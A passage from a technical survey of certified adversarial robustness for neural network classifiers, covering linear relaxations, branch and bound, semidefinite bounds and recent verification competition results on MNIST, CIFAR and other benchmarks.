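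Much of the improvement in the bound comes from training the network to suit it. Minimising ε‖g‖₁ pushes many weights to zero, and the trained MNIST network had few unstable ReLUs. In its last hidden layer, 90% of the ReLUs were always off and hardly any were unstable. Having few unstable ReLUs makes the bound tighter and faster to compute, since each one requires its own pass. When Wong and Kolter solved the linear programs exactly, they found that the backward pass gave a bound extremely close to the true minimum on the trained network, but much less close on networks with random weights or ordinary training.

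Salman and colleagues measured how much the shortcut loosened the bound for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. For a network trained on the robust loss at ε = 0.1, the backward pass gave a certified error of 18.32%. Solving every linear program exactly, including those for l and u, lowered this only to 17.24%. The true error under attack was 14.45%, so most of the gap between the certified and true errors came from the triangles. For an ordinary network at ε = 0.03, the shortcut loosened the bound more, giving 75.85% against 65.70% from the exact programs.

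Training on the bound also helps exact verifiers. Tjeng and colleagues ran their exact verifier on a network with Wong and Kolter's MNIST architecture, trained on the dual bound. At ε = 0.1 they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest safe. This took about 3.5 seconds per image, including 0.08 seconds for the final search through on-or-off choices. For at least half of the images, the solver did not have to branch.

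A certified bound can be tight even when the classifier is inaccurate. For a network with one hidden layer on HAR, Wong and Kolter found that the bound stayed within about 0.6 percentage points of the error under the fast gradient sign method for every radius from 0.05 to 1. At ε = 0.25, the bound was 64.47% and the error under attack was 64.24%, but the network misclassified 47.66% of the unperturbed inputs. At ε = 1, the bound, the error under attack and the error on unperturbed inputs were all 81.80%.

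### Flagging possible attacks

The correct class of an input is unknown once a classifier is deployed, but the same bound applies with the predicted class in its place. If the bound is positive against every other class, the network makes the same prediction everywhere within ε of the input. An attacker therefore can't have produced this input by taking a correctly classified image and moving it by at most ε to change the prediction. The system can accept the prediction in this case and flag the input in all others.

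This detector has no false negatives for attacks within the chosen ball, but it raises false alarms. On the MNIST network with the 5.82% bound, it would flag between 4.02% and 5.82% of ordinary test images. The lower figure assumes that it flags none of the 1.80% of images that the network misclassifies without an attack, and the upper figure assumes that it flags all of them. On the ordinary network, where the bound certifies no correct prediction at ε = 0.1, the detector would flag every image that the network classifies correctly. The detector can also miss ordinary mistakes, because a network can give the same wrong answer throughout the ball.

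Wong and Kolter also computed the largest radius at which the bound certifies each image, using five or six steps of Newton's method. For correctly classified MNIST images, this radius was around 0.007 with ordinary training and around 0.1 with training on the robust loss.

### Larger networks through random projections

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) removes the quadratic growth in training computation by estimating ℓ₁ norms without computing the individual entries of the vectors. It uses the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If the entries of a vector R are independent standard Cauchy variables, g·R follows a Cauchy distribution with scale ‖g‖₁, and the median of its absolute value equals this scale. Passing r random vectors through the network and taking the median absolute result therefore estimates ‖g‖₁.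 The same method handles the term for unstable ReLUs, because max(0, v) = (|v| + v)/2.

With r fixed, the computation grows only linearly with network size. In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact calculation ran out of memory at around 50,000 hidden units, while the estimate handled 4.2 million in under a second. On MNIST, ten random vectors were enough to match the test error from training with the exact bound. A pass over the training data took less than a minute and used under 700 megabytes of memory.

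An estimate can come out too low, so it can't serve as a certificate. Wong and colleagues use it only for training and compute the exact bound at test time, which is easier because the computer no longer has to store gradients. For networks where even this is impractical, they derive a bound that holds with high probability but needs many more random vectors. For the earlier MNIST network, which requires 6,572 separate estimates, 99% confidence takes ten groups of 200 vectors, with each estimated norm increased by 28%.

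They also extended the method to networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow. Each operation in the network gets its own rule for the backward pass, and software can assemble the rules automatically. This let them train residual networks, a standard design with skip connections, on CIFAR-10.

| Data and radius | Network | Test error | Certified bound on error |
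|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Small | 1.37% | 4.99% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Large | 1.08% | 3.67% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Small | 14.87% | 43.10% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Large | 12.61% | 45.66% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Large | 31.28% | 46.59% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Residual | 31.72% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Residual | 71.33% | 78.22% |

The certified error of 46.11% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 was a large improvement on the previous best, 80%. The residual network had 107,496 hidden units, and its 60 passes over the training data took about 28 hours, but the large network, with 62,464 hidden units, did almost as well. Wong and colleagues attribute the small benefit of size to the penalty on ‖g‖₁, which is often so strong that whole filters become zero and much of the network goes unused. At ε = 8/255, the radius researchers usually use for attacks, the residual network misclassified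 71.33% of the images without any attack. Training against PGD gave an error of 53% under the attacks of the time, though this was not a proven bound.

To make up for the lost capacity, they trained cascades of networks. They trained each new network only on the examples that the earlier ones could not certify. At test time, the cascade returns the first certified prediction. With residual networks at ε = 2/255, this lowered the reported certified error from 46.11% to 36.41% but raised the standard error from 31.72% to 35.93%.

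Unlike the certified error of a single network, the cascade figure is not an upper bound on error under attack, because a perturbation can change which network's prediction the cascade returns. For example, suppose inputs lie on a line and ε = 1. The first network predicts "dog" above −0.5 and "cat" below, and the second always predicts "cat". At 0, the first network's prediction can't be certified because it changes within the ball, so the cascade returns a certified "cat" from the second. If an attacker moves the input to 0.9, the first network predicts "dog" everywhere from −0.1 to 1.9 and that prediction is certified, so the cascade returns "dog".

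## Tighter linear bounds, their limit, and branch and bound

In the running example, Wong and Kolter's backward pass bounds f by 3, while the true maximum is 2. The pass is one of several methods that replace each ReLU with straight lines. Later methods of this kind choose better lines, but none can go below 3 here, because 3 is the exact optimum of the linear program built from the triangles. Reaching 2 requires either constraints that the triangles leave out or a split into cases.

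### Back-substitution

Wong and Kolter's backward pass is based on back-substitution, which works backwards from an output, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound on the output, it replaces each unit that has a positive coefficient with a linear upper bound on its activation, and each unit that has a negative coefficient with a linear lower bound. For a lower bound on the output, these choices are reversed.

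The method collects the terms for each unit at every layer, so contributions from a shared unit can cancel, as those of x2 do in the running example. IBP misses these cancellations.

*On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) treats IBP and back-substitution as one algorithm with an adjustable depth, the number of layers through which it substitutes backwards. A depth of zero everywhere gives IBP, and substituting back to the input from every layer gives the methods in this section. A hybrid that needs less computation uses IBP for the hidden layers and substitutes back only from the output. The full version also substitutes back to find every hidden unit's limits, so its computation grows with the square of the number of layers, as Salman and colleagues note. Tang's algorithm also computes each unit's IBP limits and keeps the tighter ones,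 because back-substitution with a badly chosen line can give looser limits than IBP.

### Choosing the lower line

The methods all use the top side of the triangle as the upper line and differ mainly in the slope α of the lower line αz. Two other early methods, DeepZ and Fast-Lin, make the lower line parallel to the upper one, as Wong and Kolter do.

CROWN, which *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced, chooses the slope separately for each unit and also handles activations other than ReLU. DeepPoly, published soon after, is mathematically the same method, although its implementation also accounts for floating-point rounding. For a ReLU, both set the slope to 0 or 1 by a simple rule that keeps the area between the two lines small. That area is

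½(u − l)(u − α(u + l)),

which changes linearly with α, so it is smallest at one of the two ends. The best slope by this measure is 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 if it is smaller.

The rule uses only the unit's own limits, but the best slope also depends on how the rest of the network uses the unit's output. In the running example, both ReLUs have limits of −2 and 2, so the rule ranks slopes 0 and 1 equally. The table shows the lower bounds that different slopes give on f and f − x1. The true minimum of each is 0.

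| Slope of the lower lines | Lower bound on f | Lower bound on f − x1 |
|---|---|---|
| ½ (parallel to the upper line) | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Optimised for each output | 0 | 0 |

No rule based only on l and u can be exact for both outputs, because f requires slopes of 0 and f − x1 requires slopes of ½.

α-CROWN, from *Fast and Complete* (2020), therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient steps on the final bound. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) sets out the loop: compute the bound, move every slope in the direction that tightens it, return any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1, and repeat. Each step requires another full backward pass. The bound is valid at every step, so the loop can stop at any time.

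The upper bound on f uses no lower lines, so even α-CROWN leaves it at 3.

### The limit on relaxing one layer at a time

Salman and colleagues proved that this limit applies to every method that encloses each activation in its own convex region, including IBP, DeepZ, CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method. For ReLU networks, none of these can give a better bound than the linear program with triangles, even if that program also supplies the tightest possible l and u for every unit.

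Leaving the ReLUs as they are and taking the dual of the original, non-convex problem does not get around the limit. The dual replaces each equation in the network with a weighted penalty for violating it. Once the weights are fixed, the problem separates into one small problem per unit, minimising a linear function of z and h over the ReLU's graph. A linear function has the same minimum over a curve as over the smallest convex region containing it, so replacing the true ReLU with the triangle gives the same answer. Salman and colleagues proved that the optimum of this dual equals that of the convex relaxation, for ReLU and for other common activations such as sigmoid and tanh.

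They solved the linear programs exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the gains over Wong and Kolter's backward pass were small compared with the remaining gap to the true error. One MNIST network had two hidden layers of 100 units and was trained with PGD at ε = 0.1. The backward pass bounded its error under attack at 71.34%, and the exact linear programs lowered this bound to 61.59%. An exact verifier, given an hour for each image, put the true error between 16.25% and 34.37%. At least 27% of the test images were therefore provably safe, but no method subject to the limit could certify them.

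For ten images, they also searched for the largest radius that each bound could certify and the smallest at which PGD could change the prediction. On MNIST, the PGD radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with ordinary or PGD training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained on Wong and Kolter's bound. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius for all the networks. The true threshold lies between the two radii, so part of this gap could come from PGD missing adversarial examples at smaller radii. The exact verifier's results on MNIST show that much of the gap in certified error comes from the relaxation.

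### Which functions the tighter bounds can handle exactly

A different network that computes the same function may have tighter bounds. Baader and colleagues had shown that no ReLU network computes |x| with exact interval bounds on every interval. They later found that DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can be exact for any convex piecewise linear function of one variable, including |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 2, IBP gives [0, 3]. Back-substitution with lower slopes of 0 gives a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of (x + 4)/3, which is at most 2, so it finds the exact range, [0, 2].

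Compared with DeepPoly, the triangle relaxation is also exact for exponentially more of the networks that compute a given convex function, which might make such a network easier to find by training.

With two or more variables, even very simple functions are out of reach. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network computes max(x, y) with exact triangle bounds on every box. The obvious network is y + ReLU(x − y). For x and y between 0 and 1, the top side of the triangle gives

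y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5,

although the maximum is obviously 1. The true range of this function on any box is trivial to find, because the function never falls when an input rises, so it is enough to evaluate it at two corners. As with IBP, the theorem rules out only exactness, not coming within any chosen error.

### Constraints that the triangles leave out

The triangle describes a ReLU's output using a single number, its pre-activation z. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, instead use all the inputs that make up z, each with its own interval. For the first unit of the running example, this gives two upper bounds:

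ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x1 and ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2.

The second holds because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative, and the first holds by symmetry. The top side of the triangle, (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, is the average of the two, so it is never tighter than the better one. The second unit satisfies ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2 in the same way. Adding this to 1 + x2 gives

f ≤ (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2,

which is exact. The lower bound on the margin is then 0.7, and the prediction is certified. The same kind of inequality repairs the bound on max(x, y), since ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y brings it down from 1.5 to 1.

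Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that these inequalities, together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, describe the smallest convex region for a single ReLU whose inputs range over a box. A unit with 10 inputs can have up to 1,260 of these upper bounds, and one with 100 inputs up to about 5 × 10³⁰, but an algorithm rarely needs more than a few. Given any proposed values of the inputs and the output, it can find the inequality they violate most in time proportional to the number of inputs.

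They built two verifiers on this result. OptC2V solves a linear program and adds violated inequalities as it finds them. FastC2V uses the inequalities in back-substitution, which is possible because each is still a linear upper bound on a single unit. In their experiments, FastC2V certified more images than the exact linear program with triangles, so a fast method had passed the limit. The approach still treats a unit's inputs as independent. This is correct in the first layer for an ℓ∞ ball, but in later layers the inputs are outputs of other units and usually depend on each other.

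Another way past the limit is to relax several ReLUs in the same layer together. In the running example, the possible pre-activations form a diamond, over which the two ReLU outputs never add up to more than 2. A joint relaxation therefore includes the constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which gives the exact bound. This constraint depends on the diamond. If the relaxation used only the range of each pre-activation, from −2 to 2, it would be no tighter than the two separate triangles. Baader and colleagues show that, with enough joint constraints, a network with one hidden layer can represent any function of one variable made of straight segments and have exact bounds. However, joint relaxations require more computation, because a joint region has more dimensions and many more sides than a triangle.

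### Branch and bound

Branch and bound removes the relaxation error by splitting the problem into cases. It picks an unstable ReLU and creates two branches, one where the unit is on and one where it is off. The unit is linear in each branch, so it needs no triangle relaxation. The algorithm then computes a fast bound for each branch. If a branch's bound is not good enough, the algorithm splits that branch again. The largest bound among the final branches holds for the whole ball.

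In the running example, a branch is finished when its bound on f is below 2.7.

| Branch | Upper bound on f | Maximum over the square |
|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| First unit off | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| First unit on | x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 3 |
| First unit on, second on | 2·x1 | 2 |
| First unit on, second off | x1 + x2 | 2 |

The first split finishes the branch where the first unit is off, but the other branch keeps the overall bound at 3. Splitting that branch on the second unit lowers the overall bound to 2, the exact value. The search ends with three branches rather than one for each of the four on/off combinations. In a large network, discarding branches early can avoid a very large number of cases.

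A branch also restricts the inputs. The first unit is off only where x1 + x2 ≤ 0, and a bound that ignores this can be too loose. Suppose that back-substitution in this branch gives an upper bound of 2·x1 + x2 on some output. Its maximum over the square is 3, at (1, 1), but that point isn't in the branch. For any β ≥ 0, subtracting β(x1 + x2) can only raise the expression inside the branch, so

(2 − β)x1 + (1 − β)x2

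is still a valid upper bound there. With β = 1 it becomes x1, whose maximum is 1. This is the true maximum in the branch, at (1, −1).

*Beta-CROWN* (2021) applies this idea to every split in a network. Each split has its own β, which enters the backward pass at the unit concerned, and gradient steps improve the β values together with the slopes α. In the paper's experiments, optimising β helped more than optimising α. Solving a linear program with the split constraints in every branch instead took much longer on the paper's CIFAR-10 networks. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a graphics processor running β-CROWN can bound thousands of branches at once as one batch of matrix multiplications.

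The algorithm can also split the input box, which tightens the limits on every unit at once. This works well when there are few inputs, as in many controllers for physical systems. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that the software can process tens of thousands of these boxes simultaneously. For images, splitting on ReLUs is usually the only practical choice.

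### What verifiers can now prove

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property such as robustness around one image, and a time limit. A verifier solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 benchmarks in the main track, with 3,373 problems.

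The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the methods above with extra linear constraints that it derives during the search. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

An intentionally simple entry, SuperSimple, shows roughly how much branch and bound contributes. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if these fail. It found 1,007 counterexamples, almost as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contribution of branch and bound, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed the problems that CROWN could already solve.

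The table shows the winner's results on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Fully connected | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| ImageNet (VGG16) | Convolutional | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | Residual | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

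The collision-avoidance networks are those that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017, when checking one property took from seconds to days and some runs never finished. The time limit is now under two minutes. A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest in the table, but its 18 problems include some in which the attacker can change only one pixel. The vision transformers are tiny but contain more kinds of nonlinear function, and the winner left more than a third of their problems unsolved even at ε = 1/255. For a set of traffic-sign networks with weights restricted to +1 and −1, no verifier proved any property, although the winner found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems.

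These results depend on the software being correct. Verifiers gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers recorded one wrong answer for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. On the vision transformer benchmark, the verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, far more than any other. Ladner and colleagues note that this benchmark may not expose false proofs, because its designers had removed nearly all the problems with counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

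Timeouts are still common for networks that researchers train specifically for certification. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or 5%, and these alone took almost 35 days of computing time. The share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3%, and the two highest values were for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255:

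| Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider version | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network has lower certified accuracy but may be more robust. If every timeout were a safe prediction, its accuracy under the strongest possible attack would be 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the narrower network.

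## Semidefinite bounds

In the running example, the linear program's bound on f is 3 instead of 2 because the program relaxes two ReLUs separately even though they share inputs. A semidefinite program can represent some of this dependence, but it takes far more computation. It maximises a linear function of a matrix's entries under linear constraints and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which means that the entries are the dot products of some list of vectors with one another.

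### From the gradient to a quadratic program

Raghunathan and colleagues derived a bound of this kind for networks with one hidden layer. In such a network, a wrong class's lead over the right one (the margin with its sign reversed) is

lead(x) = v · ReLU(Wx + b) + constant,

where v is the difference between the two classes' output weights.

The derivation starts by using the gradient to bound the change in the lead. Moving the input in a straight line from x to x′ changes the lead by the average gradient along the line times x′ − x. No coordinate moves by more than ε, so the lead rises by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient in the ball. Unlike the estimate behind the fast gradient sign method, this is a true upper bound. It is loose when the gradient is large in only part of the ball, because it applies the largest norm to the whole path.

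The gradient equals Wᵀ diag(v) s, where s lists the slope of each ReLU, 0 if it is off and 1 if it is on. Raghunathan and colleagues let every slope take any value from 0 to 1, independently of the others and of x, rather than finding out which combinations of slopes occur in the ball. This makes the bound looser whenever some combinations can't occur near x.

The ℓ1 norm of a vector is its largest dot product with any t whose entries lie between −1 and 1. Using this loses nothing and turns the bound on the gradient into a quadratic program:

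maximise tᵀ Wᵀ diag(v) s, with each t_j in [−1, 1] and each s_k in [0, 1].

In the running example, this is the maximum of s1(t1 + t2) + s2(t1 − t2), which is 2. The true maximum of f is also 2, so the bound is exact so far. The gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 2 wherever at least one unit is on, and all four on/off combinations occur in the square.

### Replacing numbers with vectors

The quadratic program closely resembles the maximum-cut problem, which has a well-known semidefinite relaxation. To use it, Raghunathan and colleagues first rescale the slopes so that they also run from −1 to 1. The objective is then a weighted sum of products of such numbers, with the constant 1 counted as one of them. The relaxation replaces each number with a vector of length at most 1, and each product with a dot product. Numbers are the special case in which all the vectors lie on one line, so the maximum can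 only rise. With P as the matrix of dot products, the bound is

lead(x′) ≤ lead(x) + (ε/4) · max ⟨M, P⟩.

Here M is a matrix built from W and v, and ⟨M, P⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of M and P. The maximum is over all positive semidefinite matrices P whose diagonal entries are at most 1.

This is the step that costs something in the running example. After rescaling, the objective is

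½[2·t1 + t1(s1 + s2) + t2(s1 − s2)].

Let e be the unit vector that stands for the constant 1. The objective is largest when t1 points along 2e + s1 + s2 and t2 along s1 − s2, and it then equals half the sum of the lengths of those two vectors. This gives 2 if s1 and s2 both equal e, and also if one is e and the other is −e. Vectors can also point in directions between these, unlike the numbers 1 and −1, and the maximum is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, when s1 and s2 are at 45 degrees on either side of e.

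A simpler bound uses the spectral norm ‖W‖₂, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. With d inputs, a change within an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε has Euclidean length at most ε√d, and ReLUs never increase distances. The lead therefore rises by at most ε√d ‖W‖₂ ‖v‖₂. In the running example, the three factors after ε are each √2, which gives 2.83.

| Bound on f | Value | Below 2.7? |
|---|---|---|
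| IBP | 4 | No |
| Linear program with triangles | 3 | No |
| Spectral norm | 2.83 | No |
| Semidefinite program | 2.41 | Yes |
| Quadratic program | 2 | Yes |
| True maximum | 2 | Yes |

The quadratic program is intractable for large networks. Of the four relaxations above it in the table, which all run in polynomial time, only the semidefinite one proves the prediction safe. (The extra linear constraints of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also do so.)

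This order does not always hold, because the semidefinite bound does not account for which ReLUs are stable near a given input. If we subtract 2 from both pre-activations in the example, both ReLUs stay off throughout the square. IBP and the linear program then give the correct maximum of 0, but the semidefinite bound is still 2.41 because it depends on W and v and not on b or x.

### The dual as a certificate and a regulariser

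Solving a semidefinite program at every training step would be too slow, so Raghunathan and colleagues use its dual. Let D be the number of vectors, which is one more than the number of inputs and hidden units together. For any list c of D numbers,

max ⟨M, P⟩ ≤ D · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(c_j, 0),

where λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all the eigenvalues are negative. To see why, split M into M − diag(c) and diag(c). The diagonal entries of P lie between 0 and 1, so diag(c) contributes at most the last sum. These entries add up to at most D, so the other part contributes at most D times its largest eigenvalue. The best c gives equality, but every c gives a valid bound.

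In the running example, D is 5. Setting c to zero gives a valid bound of about 3.06 on f, but this is too weak to certify the prediction. Setting c to 2 for e, 3.5 for t1 and 1.5 for each of the other three vectors makes the eigenvalue term zero. These values sum to 10, and the bound is a quarter of that, or 2.5, which certifies the prediction. Checking this certificate takes one eigenvalue calculation on a 5 × 5 matrix.

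In training, the right-hand side of the inequality is a regularisation penalty added to the ordinary loss, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights and c together. The slowest part is finding the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue of each matrix. MNIST has 45 pairs of digits, each with its own matrix, so every step picks one digit at random and updates only its nine pairs. The penalty depends on the weights alone, whereas Wong and Kolter compute a separate bound for every training image. The final values of c from training gave certificates almost as good as those from solving the semidefinite programs exactly.

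On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a network with 500 hidden units trained in this way had a test error of 4.2% and was certified to have an error of at most 35% under any attack. A network trained with a spectral norm penalty instead had an error above 35% under PGD alone.

For a network trained by other means, solving the programs afterwards takes about 10 minutes per pair of classes and 8 hours in total. Certifying an image then takes almost no time, because the same solutions apply to every image and every ε. For a network trained against PGD, the certified bound on error was far above the error under PGD, but much tighter than the spectral-norm bound.

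### Each bound on the other's network

Wong and Kolter trained a network of the same size using their linear-programming bound and gave it to Raghunathan and colleagues. The table shows the error under PGD and the two certified bounds on error for both networks at ε = 0.1.

| Network trained on | Error under PGD | Semidefinite bound | Linear-programming bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
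| Linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

The networks are about equally robust to PGD, but each bound is nearly useless on the other's network. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trace this to the conditions under which each bound is tight. The linear program is exact when no ReLU switches within the ball, and training on it produces networks close to this condition. For a typical input, about 20% of the hidden units switch in the network trained on the linear program, against 75% in the one trained on the semidefinite bound. With 500 units, the linear program needs about 375 triangles to bound the second network, and each triangle can add error.

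The semidefinite bound has the opposite weakness, because it bounds the gradient over the whole input space, including regions with no images. If a network has small gradients near real images and large ones elsewhere, the bound reflects the large ones. Training on the semidefinite bound keeps the gradient small everywhere, but training on the linear program does not penalise large gradients far from the training images.

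### A second relaxation, for deep networks

The same paper introduced a semidefinite relaxation that handles any number of layers and uses the limits around each image. It rests on an exact description of a ReLU with pre-activation z and output h:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h(h − z) = 0.

The equation forces h to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. Lower and upper limits l and u on an input or hidden unit a can also be written as a quadratic constraint, a² ≤ (l + u)a − lu. Replacing numbers with vectors again gives a semidefinite program, but this one must be solved separately for each image and each wrong class.

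In the vector version, h is perpendicular to h − z, so h lies on a sphere that has z as a diameter. The component of h along e, which represents the unit's output, is therefore at most half the sum of z's component along e and z's length. The bound is exact when z points along e or directly away from it, and loosens as z tilts away from that line. Limits on squares such as a² tighten the bound by limiting the vectors' lengths.

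Raghunathan and colleagues compare the relaxation with the linear program on the two ReLUs of the running example. The pre-activations are the vectors x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, where x1 and x2 each have a length of at most 1. The squares of the two pre-activations' lengths add up to at most 4, so the lengths themselves add up to at most 2√2. This gives

f ≤ ½(2 + 2√2) = 1 + √2,

the same value as the first semidefinite bound. The triangles amount to giving both pre-activations a length of 2 at once, which leads to ½(2 + 4) = 3.

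For a single ReLU, the triangle relaxation is at least as tight as the semidefinite one. With limits of −1 and 3, the triangle allows outputs up to 0.75 at z = 0, while the semidefinite relaxation allows outputs up to 0.87. The semidefinite program gains its advantage by treating units jointly, and this advantage grows with the size of the network. For one hidden layer with m units, d inputs and random weights of +1 and −1, the linear program's bound is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m and d are equal, the ratio of the linear bound to the semidefinite bound grows at least in proportion to √d.

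Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation on three MNIST networks, none of which were trained with it. The first two have 500 hidden units, and the third has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50. The table gives the share of 1,000 test images that each method failed to certify at ε = 0.1, with the error under PGD for comparison.

| Method | Trained on first semidefinite bound | Trained on linear program | Trained against PGD |
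|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Second semidefinite bound | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear program | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| First semidefinite bound | 35% | 93% | Not applicable |

The second relaxation gives the best certificate for every network, even those trained on another bound. This matters most for the network trained against PGD, because the linear program could prove nothing about it. Some of the remaining gap may be real vulnerability, since a stronger attack might succeed on some of the images that the relaxation failed to certify. The average margin under PGD was 1.2 on those images and 4.5 on the certified ones.

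### When the relaxation is exact

*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) gives conditions under which the second relaxation is exact for a modified problem. In that problem, the attacker looks for the smallest Euclidean change to the input that brings the network's output within a distance ρ of a chosen target. The usual attack only has to make a wrong class score higher than the correct one, which corresponds to letting ρ go to infinity while the target moves away.

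For a single ReLU with a target output of 1 and a starting input of −1, the relaxation is exact except when ρ is at least ½ and less than 1. For one hidden layer, Zhang proved that it is exact if ρ is small enough and the target is not too far from the starting pre-activations. It is also trivially exact if ρ is so large that the original input already satisfies the constraint.

The relaxation is usually loose with more than one layer. Applying a ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, yet the relaxation can be loose for the two-layer version even when it is exact for the one-layer version. When Zhang tested it on a convolutional network, it was exact for all the images with only the first layer, and for none with two or more layers. For the usual attack problem, it is generally loose even with one hidden layer, as in the running example, where it gives 2.41 instead of 2.

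### Cost and attempts to scale

In the 2018 experiments, each semidefinite program took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor, and each linear program took about 5. The standard solvers, called interior-point methods, scale badly with network size. According to *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020), the solvers' running time grows as the sixth power of the number of units and their memory use as the fourth, so doubling the number of units multiplies the running time by 64.

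Dathathri and colleagues wrote a solver that works only on the dual, again written as a largest-eigenvalue problem. The solver never stores the matrix, because it can multiply the matrix by a vector using only forward and backward passes through the network. Its memory use grows linearly with the number of units, and it can stop at any step with a valid bound. For a convolutional MNIST network trained against attacks, certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 rose from 1% with linear programming to 88% with this solver. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it rose from 6% to 40%.

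Semidefinite relaxations also become harder to solve as networks get deeper. Interior-point solvers are reliable only if some allowed matrix has all its eigenvalues strictly above zero. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* that such matrices disappear with depth. One cause is hidden units that are always off but that the verifier hasn't detected, since each one forces a zero onto the diagonal. On MNIST networks with 20 units per layer, the original method solved 98% of the problems at 8 layers, 14% at 10 and none at 12.

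Ueda and colleagues found that removing the limits l and u on hidden units raised the success rate to 100% at 12 layers and 66% at 16, with little loss in the bound. Raghunathan and colleagues, by contrast, certified fewer than 10% of images without those limits. Ueda and colleagues used much narrower networks and averaged the change in the bound over problems that every method could solve, so their result doesn't show that wider networks can do without the limits.

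In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) handle all the wrong classes in one program, with extra variables that select the most dangerous class. They also substitute out most ReLUs that are always on. The table compares this with an earlier method that solves one program per class. The counts are certified images out of those classified correctly, and the times are per image.

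| Network | One program for all classes | One program per class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 layers of 100 | 25 of 96, 1.6 hours | 41 of 96, 1 hour |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | 71 of 100, 1.4 hours | 56 of 100, 3.4 hours |
| CIFAR-100, fully connected | 121 of 139, 35 minutes | About 26 hours for a single image |

The gain is largest when there are many classes, but the CIFAR-100 result is modest because the network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly and ε was just 0.001.

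Another way to save time is to run the semidefinite program only where a faster bound fails. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cascading Robustness Verification* for an MNIST network trained on a semidefinite bound. Total time fell from 156 to 72 minutes. Certified accuracy rose from 22% to 36% because the semidefinite solver often failed to converge on images that the linear program could certify. Unlike the cascades of networks that Wong and colleagues built, this cascade is sound because every verifier examines the same network.

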